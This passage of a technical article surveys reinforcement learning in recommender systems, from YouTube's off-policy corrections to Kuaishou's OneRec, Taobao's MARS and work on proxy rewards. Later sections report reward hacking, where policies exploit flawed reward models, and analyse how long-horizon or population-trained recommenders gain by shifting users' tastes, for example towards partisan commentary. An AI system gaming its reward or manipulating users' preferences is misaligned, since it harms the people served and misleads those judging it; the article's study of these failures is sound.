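For K = 16, the multiplier is 16 × 0.99¹⁵, or about 13.8, at p = 0.01, and 16 × 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.08, at p = 0.3. A video at 1 percent appears on about 15 percent of pages, and raising it to 2 percent almost doubles that. A video at 30 percent already appears on 99.7 percent of pages, so raising its probability further barely changes how often it appears. The multiplier therefore raises promising but unlikely videos quickly and stops once they are almost sure to appear, which leaves probability for other videos.

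A second simulation tests this with pages of two items. One item is worth 10, another 9, and the other eight 1 each. The logging policy shows them all equally often. The standard correction puts nearly all the probability on the best item and doesn't reflect how much better the second-best item is than the rest. The top-K correction splits the probability between the best two items, roughly 0.6 to 0.4 by Rawat's reading of the published chart.

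### Exploring by sampling

Importance weights need logs with good coverage, so the recommender has to show people some videos that the old system would have left out. YouTube could not pick videos entirely at random, the way the Atari agent picked actions, so it samples from the policy's own probabilities (Boltzmann exploration). A fast search finds many more highly rated videos than fit on the page. The system fills some slots with the top-rated videos and the rest with random draws from the others, favouring those with higher probabilities. This limits the damage from a bad draw, but the policy never shows videos that the search did not return.

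The team first tested whether sampling did harm. Using the same trained model for everyone, it showed sampled pages to a small group of users and the model's top choices to the rest. Watch time did not differ significantly between the groups.

The next experiment measured whether data from exploration improved the model. It divided users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 percent. The 90 percent group and one of the small groups received top choices from a model trained on data from those two groups. The other small group received sampled pages from a model trained on its own data and that of the 90 percent group. Both models therefore had the same amount of data, but only the second had learned from exploration. Watch time was 0.07 percent higher in the group that received sampled pages. Sampling alone had made no detectable difference, so the gain probably came from the data. The gain was small,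 but only 5 percent of users received sampled pages, and Chen and colleagues expected a larger one once every user did.

### What the YouTube tests measured

The later experiments were A/B tests lasting several days, using models trained continuously on data less than a day old. Their main measure was watch time, which is a proxy for what viewers want. The return was the sum of rewards over the 4 to 10 hours after each recommendation. Each percentage in the table is the difference from the control in the same row.

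| Change | Control | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on exploration data | The same amount of data without exploration | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Standard importance weights | Examples weighted by reward alone | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard importance weights | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K reduced to 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | Not reported |
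| Cap raised from e³ to e⁵ | Cap of e³ | −0.52% | Not reported |

With the standard correction, nearly three times as many of the generator's nominations came from outside the control model's top ranks. Chen and colleagues interpret the increase in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. But if people watched more videos in about the same total time, they spent slightly less time on each, and some may have been giving up on videos sooner.

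The evidence for the top-K correction is stronger because the team tested both adding and removing it. Adding it raised watch time by 0.85 percent, and removing it in a later test, by setting K back to 1, lowered watch time by 0.66 percent. Setting K to 2 lowered it by 0.35 percent, while K = 32 did about as well as K = 16. In a follow-up test, K = 8 did 0.15 percent better than K = 16.

Raising the cap to e⁵ allowed a single example to have a weight of up to 148, and the resulting loss of 0.52 percent was more than half of the gain from the top-K correction. A team with a correctly derived gradient but a badly chosen cap could easily conclude that reinforcement learning didn't work.

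These experiments tested components in succession, so the gains don't add up to a total. Each successful change went into the production system, which then became the next control and supplied the next experiment's logs. As Rawat points out, the tests also do not isolate the benefit of long-horizon learning. The test and control models always used the same reward function, and the team reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model that learned only from immediate rewards. Both simulations leave out the viewer's state. The experiments are good evidence that correcting for the logging policy improves recommendations, but the gains might have been just as large with a contextual bandit.

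### Learning values from logs

Q-learning is an obvious alternative because it can train on another policy's data without importance weights. Chen and colleagues rejected it because value-based methods can become unstable with neural networks and often need extensive tuning, though they did not run a comparison. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the logs when it trains offline, with no new data to correct its mistakes.

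Suppose a viewer has just finished a video, and the logs contain no data on ten of the possible next ones. Each is really worth 10 minutes of viewing, but the network's estimates are wrong by up to 4 minutes in either direction. Q-learning uses the highest estimate as its target, so it is likely to pick one near 13 or 14. That error then raises the estimate for the previous video, and the one before that. An agent that could act would show the overrated video, observe 10 minutes and correct its estimate, but an agent trained only on logs has no data to correct the error.

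Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the usual training error:

λ × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action)]

The sum runs over all available actions, and its logarithm is close to the highest estimate, so the penalty is large when some other action has a much higher estimate than the logged one. Suppose the logged video has an estimate of 10 and an unlogged one has 14. The bracket equals about 14.02 − 10 = 4.02, and training pushes the unlogged estimate down. If that estimate falls to 8, the bracket shrinks to 0.13 and the downward push nearly disappears. The logged video's estimate stays close to the evidence because the usual training error still compares it with observed rewards.

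The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough and certain technical conditions hold, the learned estimate of a policy's overall value is no higher than its true value. Subtracting the logged action's estimate keeps the penalty from being too severe, but it also means that individual actions can still be overestimated. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simpler penalty that only pushes estimates down tends to make them far too low. Kumar and colleagues also show that their method amounts to maximizing return on the logged data minus a term that grows as the policy departs from the logging policy. A stronger penalty therefore limits improvement, and Meta's engineers found that a strong one left their bidding policy almost unchanged.

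On benchmarks, the method helped most when the data came from a mixture of policies, as recommender logs do. With data from a single policy, its advantage over earlier offline methods was usually small. It also did well with very little data. Trained on 1 percent of an earlier agent's recorded play, it scored about 14,000 points in the Atari game Q*bert, while the best earlier method scored fewer than 400. With 10 percent of the data, however, an earlier method beat it on two of the five games tested.

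In a pricing simulation by Rawat, this caution prevented a collapse in returns but did worse than copying the logged policy. A shop has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods and chooses one of ten prices in each. The methods learned from 500 logged episodes of a sensible pricing rule with some random variation. Q-learning without protection earned 24.7 percent of the best possible return, while three cautious methods, including conservative Q-learning, earned about 92 percent. Simply imitating the logged prices earned 96.8 percent, because the logging policy was already very good. A new policy therefore has to beat the existing one to be worth deploying, not just avoid collapse.

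LinkedIn has fully deployed conservative Q-learning for notifications. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with the same two actions as Facebook's and a similar reward. Candidate notifications arrive at irregular times, so the agent discounts later rewards by the time elapsed instead of the number of decisions. A visit to the site tomorrow is therefore worth the same however many notifications the system considers before then. In a live A/B test, the agent outperformed LinkedIn's existing combination of supervised predictions. Because there are two actions instead of a million, LinkedIn can log many examples of each, and Q-learning takes its maximum over only two estimates.

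Implicit Q-learning, another of the cautious methods in Rawat's simulation, never evaluates unlogged actions during training. It estimates how good the better logged actions are by penalizing underestimates more than overestimates. If two equally common actions are worth 4 and 10, ordinary averaging gives an estimate of 7, while a 70–30 weighting of the errors gives 8.2. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports live A/B tests of policies trained with this approach, in a system that decides how much to reward people for engaging with adverts.

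### Correcting over a whole session

YouTube's approximation ignores the later choices that contributed to a return. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether including some of those choices helps. They used Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions from a music service. The agent recommends one track at a time, so it doesn't need the top-K multiplier.

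A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. Tracks that the listener searched for become part of the state, but the agent receives no reward for them. The reward is 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for listening to a track, depending on how much of it the listener heard. The discount factor is 0.9.

For each track, the importance weight is the product of the ratio for that choice and the ratios for the next few, up to ten in all. In the documentary example, the new policy would almost never choose the music clip that came next, so the clip's ratio would be close to zero and the misleading session would hardly count. The extra ratios take little compute because the network processes a listener's whole history at once, whereas YouTube built a separate training example for each choice. The method still leaves out the ratios for earlier choices, so it does not correct for how often the new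 policy would reach each state.

The cap on the weights is 0.5, much lower than YouTube's 20. The new policy starts as a copy of the estimated logging policy, so every weight starts at 1 and the cap immediately cuts it to 0.5. Training then divides by the sum of the weights in each batch, so only their relative sizes matter. As a result, the correction never gives a neglected track extra weight, and only reduces the influence of sequences that the new policy is less than half as likely to choose as the estimated logging policy.

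Matveev and colleagues worked entirely offline. They estimated each policy's return per session by combining the logged rewards with predictions from a model of listeners' feedback:

| Training method | Estimated return per session |
|---|---|
| Predict the next recommended track | 0.6046 |
| Predict only tracks that people liked or finished | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE without importance weights | 0.6130 |
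| REINFORCE with 1 ratio | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE with 5 ratios | 0.6292 |
| REINFORCE with 10 ratios | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE with 15 ratios | 0.6295 |

Without a correction, REINFORCE did worse than a supervised model that learned which tracks people liked or finished. The first ratio raised the estimate by 2 percent, which put REINFORCE ahead of the supervised model. The next nine ratios added 0.9 percent in total, and using fifteen gave no further gain.

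The 0.9 percent gain from ten ratios is the direct evidence for correcting beyond one step, and it is weak. The gain shrank to 0.2 percent when Matveev and colleagues used only the feedback model's predictions. An estimate based only on importance weights was highest with five ratios, but it put the return at about 1.47, two and a half times the average in the logs, so it deserves little trust. The paper gives no confidence intervals for any of these differences.

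Matveev and colleagues also tried choosing each track by simulating several possible sequences of eight tracks, predicting the listener's response to each, and playing the first track of the best sequence. Simulating more sequences raised the predicted return for every model, and the supervised model trained on liked and finished tracks slightly overtook REINFORCE. But they used the same feedback model to choose and score the sequences, so the improvement may exist only in its predictions, as they acknowledge. They also did not train a version of REINFORCE on immediate rewards alone, a comparison also missing at YouTube. They plan to check their offline estimates against A/B tests on a short-video platform.

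## Reinforcement learning for recommenders that generate their lists

In YouTube's system, a separate ranker makes the final choice from the candidate generator's output. Several Chinese platforms now use a different design called generative recommendation, in which one sequence model takes a person's history as input and generates codes for the items to show. It generates these codes much as a language model generates words, so engineers can train it with reinforcement learning methods developed for language models.

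### Items as short codes

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has billions of videos, too many for a model to treat each one as a separate word. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains how the company describes each video with three codes instead. A neural network turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and images into a list of numbers, producing similar lists for videos that appeal to the same people. A clustering algorithm then uses these numbers to sort the videos into 8,192 groups, and a video's group number is its first code. Subtracting the group's average from the video's numbers leaves the details that the first code misses. Clustering those remainders gives the second code, and repeating the process gives the third. The first code might correspond roughly to cooking, the second to noodle dishes and the third to quick recipes.

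The model chooses one code at a time, so its probability of recommending a video is a product:

P(video | viewer) = P(code 1 | viewer) × P(code 2 | viewer, code 1) × P(code 3 | viewer, codes 1 and 2)

If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, the video's probability is their product, 1 percent. A language model computes the probability of a sentence in the same way. Engineers can therefore sample outputs, compute the exact probability of each, and raise or lower it. A conventional cascade of retrieval and ranking stages doesn't provide this probability, because several models and rules together determine what appears.

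OneRec first learns to predict the videos that Kuaishou's older recommender showed, so it imitates that recommender, including its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning then lets it improve by learning from its own recommendations.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. It judges each output against other outputs for the same user. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source generative recommender, uses it in these steps:

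1. The current policy generates several items for one user.
2. A scoring rule or a reward model gives each item a score. A reward model is a network that learns from logs to predict how people respond.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the item's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of items with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest.

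Suppose the policy generates four videos for our viewer. Their mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Video | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle recipe | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.00 |
| Knife skills | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| Street food | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| News clip | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.67 |

The noodle recipe gets three times the upward push of the street food video, and the news clip gets a strong downward push. Each video's advantage depends on the other scores in the group. If the other three videos had all scored 0.9, the street food video's score of 0.7 would have given it a negative advantage. If all four had scored the same, the policy would have learned nothing from them.

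The policy usually makes several updates from one batch of outputs, so its probabilities drift from those that produced the batch. GRPO corrects for this with the importance weight ρ, the current probability divided by the old one, and limits it by clipping. Each output contributes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. If the noodle recipe started at 10 percent, it stops contributing once its probability passes 12 percent. MiniOneRec also penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model. OneRec omits this penalty because its supervised training continues alongside the reinforcement learning.

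### OneRec's rewards and live results

OneRec's main reward comes from a model that predicts clicks, likes, long views and other responses, and learns to combine them into a single "P-Score" for each viewer and video. During training, the policy generates 512 video recommendations for each of a random 1 percent of users, and the reward model scores each recommendation. Engineers can also adjust the reward for business reasons. When low-quality content farms exceeded a target share of recommendations, the team scaled down the scores of their videos, which cut the videos' exposure by 9.6 percent without reducing watch time.

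By June 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite, which together have 400 million daily users. Its successor, which the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes, has a cheaper architecture and learns from real viewers' responses. The company's main measure is the time that people spend in the app:

| Change | Compared with | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
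| OneRec alone | The older cascade | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| OneRec, with the reward model selecting from its output | The older cascade | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| Reinforcement learning with the P-Score | OneRec without it | +0.26% | +0.22% |
| OneRec-V2 | The first OneRec | +0.47% | +0.74% |

Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1 percent as statistically significant, though neither report gives confidence intervals. On its own, the generator only matched the cascade on time spent, and likes fell by 2 percent or more. The gain over the cascade appeared when the reward model re-scored the generated videos before users saw them, so this version of OneRec still benefited from something like a ranker. Matching the cascade was still valuable because OneRec costs about a tenth as much to operate.

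In the main OneRec-V2 test, only some of the test group's requests went to the new model. In a separate group whose requests all went to the new model, likes, comments and similar responses rose by about 10 to 31 percent compared with the first OneRec. But views of "cold-start" videos, which are too new to have much of a record, fell by 45 percent on Kuaishou and 37 percent on Kuaishou Lite. Shared codes ought to help new videos, since the model can apply what it has learned about similar ones, but any such help did not prevent the drop in this test.

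Other companies report larger gains from the generative design than from further training. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a 15-day randomized test on the shopping site 1688. The new system brought in 25.3 percent more sales value than a traditional recommender, but only 3.4 percent more than the site's existing generative one.

### Why the updates become unstable

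Three codes with 8,192 possible values each give about 550 billion combinations, most of which match no video. OneRec mostly avoided these invalid combinations after supervised training, but reinforcement learning pushed the share of valid outputs below 50 percent. The team attributes this to a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of a poor video moves most of that probability to the output that is already most likely. Other valid codes also lose probability, until they are barely more likely than invalid ones.

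The team addressed this by adding a second reward, for validity. They picked 5 of every 128 generated outputs at random, rewarded the valid ones, and ignored the invalid ones because penalizing them would have caused more squeezing. The share of valid outputs rose to 95 percent. Picking the 5 most probable outputs worked less well, because the model learned to produce valid codes only among its top choices.

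GRPO's update rule causes further trouble. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, identify three weaknesses and analyse a replacement called Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), which OneRec-V2 already used. They compare how strongly each method changes a chosen code's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. With p as the code's current probability and q as its old one, and leaving out averaging, the sizes are:

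GRPO: |A| × (p / q) × (1 − p), or zero where the objective is clipped

GBPO: |A| × p × (1 − p) / d

For a positive advantage, d is the larger of q and p. For a negative advantage, it is the larger of q and 1 − p. These examples assume an advantage of 1 or −1 and ε = 0.2:

| Code | Old probability | Current probability | GRPO update | GBPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and now more likely | 10% | 13% | 0 | 0.87 |
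| Bad, but now much more likely | 2% | 20% | 8 | 0.2 |
| Bad, and already rare | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The first row shows the loss of gradient. GRPO clips the example, so the policy learns nothing more from it. In the second row, the negative update grows without limit as the ratio p / q rises, so a few bad examples can dominate training. The third row shows the insensitivity to confidence. The policy hardly ever chooses this code, yet GRPO still pushes its probability down hard. GBPO keeps every example active, limits both positive and negative updates, and shrinks them as the policy becomes confident in the right direction. Zheng and colleagues mainly use a version that applies one factor to all of an item's codes and has a looser limit on negative updates.

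The third weakness matters when a recommender learns from another system's logs. Kuaishou cannot recover the probabilities with which its older cascade chose videos, so OneRec-V2 sets the ratio to 1 for those examples. Clipping the ratio then has no effect, however large the update becomes.

Zheng and colleagues tested the methods on Amazon product reviews and Steam game reviews. A fixed ranking model scored 32 candidates for each user, and the top five earned a reward of 1. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of users whose true next item appeared in the top ten, and counted a run as collapsed if this share fell more than two percentage points below its best. On Steam, all 15 runs of GRPO and four related methods collapsed, but none of the three GBPO runs did. However, the best model saved before each collapse was often as accurate as GBPO's. One GRPO variant averaged 9.08 percent,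 compared with 9.01 percent for GBPO. A team that stops training before a collapse may therefore gain little accuracy from GBPO.

Knowledge distillation is a simpler method that trains the generator to reproduce the ranking model's preferences among the candidates, without reinforcement learning. In single runs on the Amazon data, knowledge distillation and GBPO each led on six of twelve measures, and neither collapsed. All of these experiments were offline. OneRec-V2's live tests show that GBPO can train a production recommender, but they do not compare it with another update rule on the same reward.

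### MARS chooses settings for an existing pipeline

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, uses a language model for a narrower task. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that writes the settings of a conventional recommendation pipeline for each user. It chooses which stages to run, which three to seven retrieval channels to use, how many candidates each supplies, which prediction models to use, and how to weight their scores. Most numbers must stay close to their defaults; for example, the model can change the number of candidates a channel supplies by at most 20 percent.

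The model first imitates a larger language model, which raises the share of correctly formatted answers from 1.0 to 99.8 percent. It then learns from comparisons between settings and finally trains with GRPO. For each stored request, it proposes up to 32 configurations, and the software discards the invalid ones and keeps the eight most different. A sandbox runs the recommendation pipeline with each configuration without showing the lists to users, and a frozen reward model predicts the clicks, purchases and sales value of each list.

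The team initially scored each list by checking whether it contained products that the user later clicked or bought. In 52 percent of requests, every candidate got the same score, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. The reward model almost never produces such ties. The sandbox returned exactly the same list in 92.5 percent of repeated runs, but it uses the current catalogue and other live data, so it cannot fully reconstruct what the user would have seen at the time.

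Several safeguards separate the language model from live requests:

- The model prepares configurations in the background, and the live pipeline reads the latest valid one from a cache, so shoppers never wait for it.
- Software checks the format, model names and numerical limits before saving a configuration and again before using it.
- If the cache has no valid entry or responds too slowly, the pipeline uses its default settings. This happens for 5 to 15 percent of requests.
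- A kill switch restores the defaults for everyone.

These checks catch invalid settings, but not valid settings that work badly. In one live test, run before the later training stages, the team removed the experts' advice from the model's prompt. More than 99 percent of requests still had a valid configuration, yet the share of visitors who bought something on the flash-sale page was 27 percent lower than with the default settings.

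The full system did much better in two-week A/B tests, which gave MARS and the default settings 5 percent of traffic each. The comparison included requests that fell back to the defaults. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Taobao page | Share of visitors who bought | Sales value |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidized goods | +5.22% (4.58 to 5.86) | +7.34% (6.18 to 8.51) |
| Flash sales | +3.88% (2.62 to 5.15) | +4.83% (4.15 to 5.50) |
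| Feed shown after payment | +2.24% (0.10 to 4.43) | +7.17% (1.56 to 12.77) |

On two other pages, the share of visitors who clicked rose by 1.08 and 2.27 percent. These are large gains for a mature platform, but reinforcement learning accounts for only part of them. On the subsidized goods page, sales value was already 5.32 percent above the default before the GRPO stage, and GRPO raised the gain to 7.34 percent. On the flash-sale page, GRPO raised the gain from 3.08 to 4.83 percent. The figures for the earlier stages come from single tests without confidence intervals.

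### Learning the reward model's errors

GRPO moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even if the score is wrong. In the four-video example, suppose the noodle recipe should have scored 0.3 instead of 0.9. It would still get the largest upward push, and no viewer's response would correct the mistake. A program can check a mathematical answer, but nothing can verify a recommendation before someone sees it. Conservative Q-learning guards against a similar problem.

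Companies often use their production ranker as the reward model. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Kuaishou's shopping service. A ranker learns mostly from items that people have already seen, so its scores for other items may be poor. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much JD.com's ranker could teach its generator. They compared where the two models ranked the item that each user chose next. Among 50 candidates, the item's average position was 15.8 in the generator's ranking and 15.3 in the ranker's. Among 128 candidates, the ranker did slightly worse than the generator.

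The ranker helped more when the generator had ranked the right item low. When that item was outside the top third of the generator's 50 candidates, the ranker moved it up by 11.4 places on average. Some of that improvement comes from selecting the generator's worst cases, because a random ordering would have placed those items near the middle, about five places higher than the generator did.

*GenRec* (2026) reports direct evidence of the problem at JD.com. Without a gating mechanism in the reward, GRPO achieved higher reward-model scores than the supervised model, but the share of cases in which the correct item appeared in the top 50 fell from 71.9 to 69.8 percent. With the gate, GRPO improved both measures.

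The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a milder case in live traffic, from an experiment that rewarded only the predicted probability of viewing. Training on outputs from the current policy instead of the pre-trained model raised that probability by 5.6 percent but barely changed time spent in the app. The report attributes the difference to "slight reward hacking", in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

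Reward hacking can also make recommendations more alike. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) examines a reward model that predicts preferences from the behaviour of similar users, and attributes the hacking to the part of the score that does not depend on the user. On Amazon beauty products, models trained on this reward chose 482 to 776 different items as their top recommendations, depending on the learning rate. Models trained on random rewards chose 793 to 878, so the reward itself accounts for much of the narrowing.

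The evidence for MARS is less clear. Switching from the matching formula to the reward model increased the share of buyers on both pages tested, but sales value on the subsidized goods page fell by 0.74 percent. The reward model estimates sales value by multiplying predicted clicks, predicted purchases and displayed prices, so its errors can compound. It is never trained on actual sales values. The fall may also be due to chance, since the team gives no confidence interval. The gains in the main A/B tests show that any errors in the reward model did not outweigh its benefits during those two weeks.

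One remedy is to use the reward model only where it seems reliable. Xu and colleagues apply GRPO to an example only if the generator ranks the correct item poorly and the ranker clearly separates that item from irrelevant ones. Otherwise, they use supervised learning alone. In a live test at JD.com, this increased views of product pages by a statistically significant 0.43 percent.

OneRec-V2 learns from viewers' actual behaviour instead of the reward model's predictions. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched others of similar length. Videos that score in the top quarter on this comparison get an advantage of +1, videos the viewer marked as disliked get −1, and the rest are ignored. In live tests against the first OneRec, this increased time in Kuaishou's main app by 0.30 percent, compared with 0.27 percent for a version of OneRec-V2 that used the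 reward model. That difference is too small to favour either method, and the reward model produced much larger increases in likes and comments. Learning from viewers also requires feedback on videos the model itself chose, and Kuaishou had too little of it until OneRec was serving a substantial share of its traffic.

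## Rewards that stand in for what users want

Watch time is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that engineers use in place of the outcome they want. YouTube's experiments relied on it, as does OneRec-V2, which learns from real viewers. Even with real viewers, a long view can mean either that the video was useful or that the viewer was too tired to stop watching.

### What a platform can observe

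Logs don't record whether people were glad they watched, and an app's design can further limit what they do record. *KuaiRand* (2022), a public dataset from Kuaishou, describes the app's most-used interface, where videos start automatically. Viewers never click on a video there, so view time becomes an important sign of whether they liked it. Twitter had more signals, though some were ambiguous, since people also reply to tweets that annoy them. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, its ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

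Milli and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which observers infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people give when asked. The two can differ, especially when the behaviour is quick or habitual.

Retention, the share of users who come back, is closer to what a company wants than clicks are. A misleading thumbnail can get a click but is less likely to bring someone back next week. But retention takes longer to measure, and it reflects dozens of recommendations as well as other things in the user's life. If Spotify judges a podcast recommendation by the next 60 days of listening, it has no complete results for a show released last week.

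### Surveys and early signals

The most direct remedy is to ask users whether they were satisfied. Few answer, so engineers train a model on the answers they have to predict the rest. Suppose a platform surveys one view in a thousand and finds that viewers who finish a video and then open the creator's page usually say they were satisfied, while those who finish it and close the app often don't. The model can then estimate satisfaction for the other 999 views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews several systems of this kind. Systems that use reinforcement learning treat satisfaction as a rare reward and sometimes break it into more frequent partial rewards.

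The review also warns that most of these methods still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline training. Predicted satisfaction is the output of a learned reward model, so a policy can exploit that model's errors. The predictions may also mainly reflect the kind of people who answer surveys.

Another approach is to predict the late outcome from early behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) applies this to podcasts on Spotify. Suppose that, in the first week, new listeners to one show return on four days and new listeners to another return on only one. Records of older shows indicate how well the first week predicts the full 60 days, so the system can already favour the first show. It revises its estimates for both shows as more days pass. Shows in the same category differ widely in how well they keep their listeners, so the system can't rely on the category average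 alone.

A 2025 paper with the same main title, *Impatient Bandits*, reports that optimizing engagement over 60 days had already brought "substantial benefits" compared with short-term measures. The early signals are reliable only while their relationship to the later outcome holds. For instance, if a new policy raises first-week listening by sending reminders, that listening may no longer predict listening in the second month.

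### Optimizing return visits at Kuaishou

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained an agent to bring people back to Kuaishou sooner. Their system, RLUR, works on top of eight models that predict different responses to a video, such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. At each request, the agent chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest totals:

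score = w₁ × predicted watch time + w₂ × predicted likes + … + w₈ × predicted comments

Weighted sums like this are a common way to combine several objectives. Kuaishou's baseline system found its weights with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples settings and focuses later samples around those that score best. RLUR instead learns to choose weights that suit the viewer and the moment.

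The agent tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of the first session and the start of the second, and so on. The discount factor of 0.95 applies once per session. If it applied at every request, the return time would count for very little in the early choices of a long session.

Return times are noisy, and they differ greatly between heavy and occasional users. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each actual return time by a predicted one. The predicted time is a cutoff time multiplied by the probability that the person will stay away longer than that. With a cutoff of 20 hours, someone with a 50 percent chance of staying away longer has a predicted time of 10 hours. Returning after 15 hours gives a ratio of 15/10 = 1.5. A heavy user with a 10 percent chance has a predicted time of 2 hours, so returning after 3 hours gives the same ratio. Cai and colleagues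 cap the ratio at 3 and train separate policies for heavy and occasional users so that heavy users don't dominate.

The delay causes another problem, because the policy may have changed considerably by the time someone returns. Cai and colleagues use regularization meant to reduce the influence of examples where the policy has changed most. They also add immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The final objective weights the estimates of return time and of these immediate rewards equally, so RLUR still optimizes engagement as well as retention.

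The team used a simulator built from the KuaiRand data to test the value of looking beyond a user's next return. With a basic version that considered only the next return, simulated users came back after 2.001 days on average. Raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.9 cut this to 1.961 days, and the full system cut it to 1.892.

In a live test that split users at random, RLUR's advantage over the cross-entropy method levelled off after about 100 days:

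| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| How often people opened the app | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Retention the next day | +0.053% |
| Retention after seven days | +0.063% |

Cai and colleagues treat changes of 0.1 percent in daily users and 0.01 percent in retention as statistically significant, but they give no confidence intervals. They also don't explain why most measures rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20. The team did not test a one-step version on real users, so the live gain may also come from fitting the weights to each request. A quicker return doesn't prove greater satisfaction either, because people also open apps out of habit.

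### Why a long horizon can favour changing the user

An agent that learns from later rewards can earn more by finding what people like. It can also earn more by making them easier to please. Suppose a viewer will watch two videos, and the first affects her taste in the second:

| First video | Minutes watched | Best second video | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 6 | Another documentary | 6 |
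| Partisan commentary | 4 | More partisan commentary | 10 |

A one-step learner compares 6 with 4 and shows the documentary. A long-horizon learner with γ = 0.9 compares

documentary: 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4

commentary: 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13

and shows the commentary, which she currently likes less. It makes this choice whenever γ is above 0.5. The agent needs no concept of manipulation to do this, because the reward counts minutes and ignores why she watched. The same numbers could describe a first jazz record that leads to a lifelong pleasure.

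In this example, the choice depends on how much of the future the reward covers. A contextual bandit would also choose the commentary if its single reward were total watch time over the next 60 days.

A long horizon can also protect viewers by giving the agent a reason to avoid misleading thumbnails. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) simulates users who choose documents by topic, but whose satisfaction depends on quality and affects their later behaviour. An agent in that setting can do better over time by recommending good documents. But the users' interests also change with what they read, and one purpose of the experiments was to study how agents "learn to influence user interests". A long horizon can therefore discourage clickbait while also encouraging the agent to change people's tastes.

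### Hidden incentives in one-step learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting the discount factor to zero may not remove the incentive, because other parts of the training process can bring it back. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks could improve its score by predicting better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

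One small experiment gave agents two actions. "Cooperate" subtracts half a point now but adds a full point at the next step, whatever the agent does then. "Defect" has neither effect. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and plain policy-gradient learners almost always did. The experiment then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, because those that had been cooperating were collecting the extra points when population-based training compared them, and so they were copied.

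One-step Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without this outer process, and cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its actions tended to repeat, so its experience was mostly cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Its value estimates credited the difference to the current action.

Milli and colleagues note that platforms also use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that best retain users. A company that always keeps the winner of a long retention test could therefore favour a ranker that changes people, even if it was trained only to predict the next click.

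Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step a reader of some type arrives, and the recommender chooses a type of article for the top position. Seeing the article increases that reader type's interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see become more likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Usually, only one type of reader remained by the end.

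The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the result concerns how training exploits them, not whether real readers respond this way. The recommender was a supervised classifier, not a long-horizon reinforcement learning agent. A proposed remedy rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. It worked in the two-action test but not on the simulated news site.

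### User tampering

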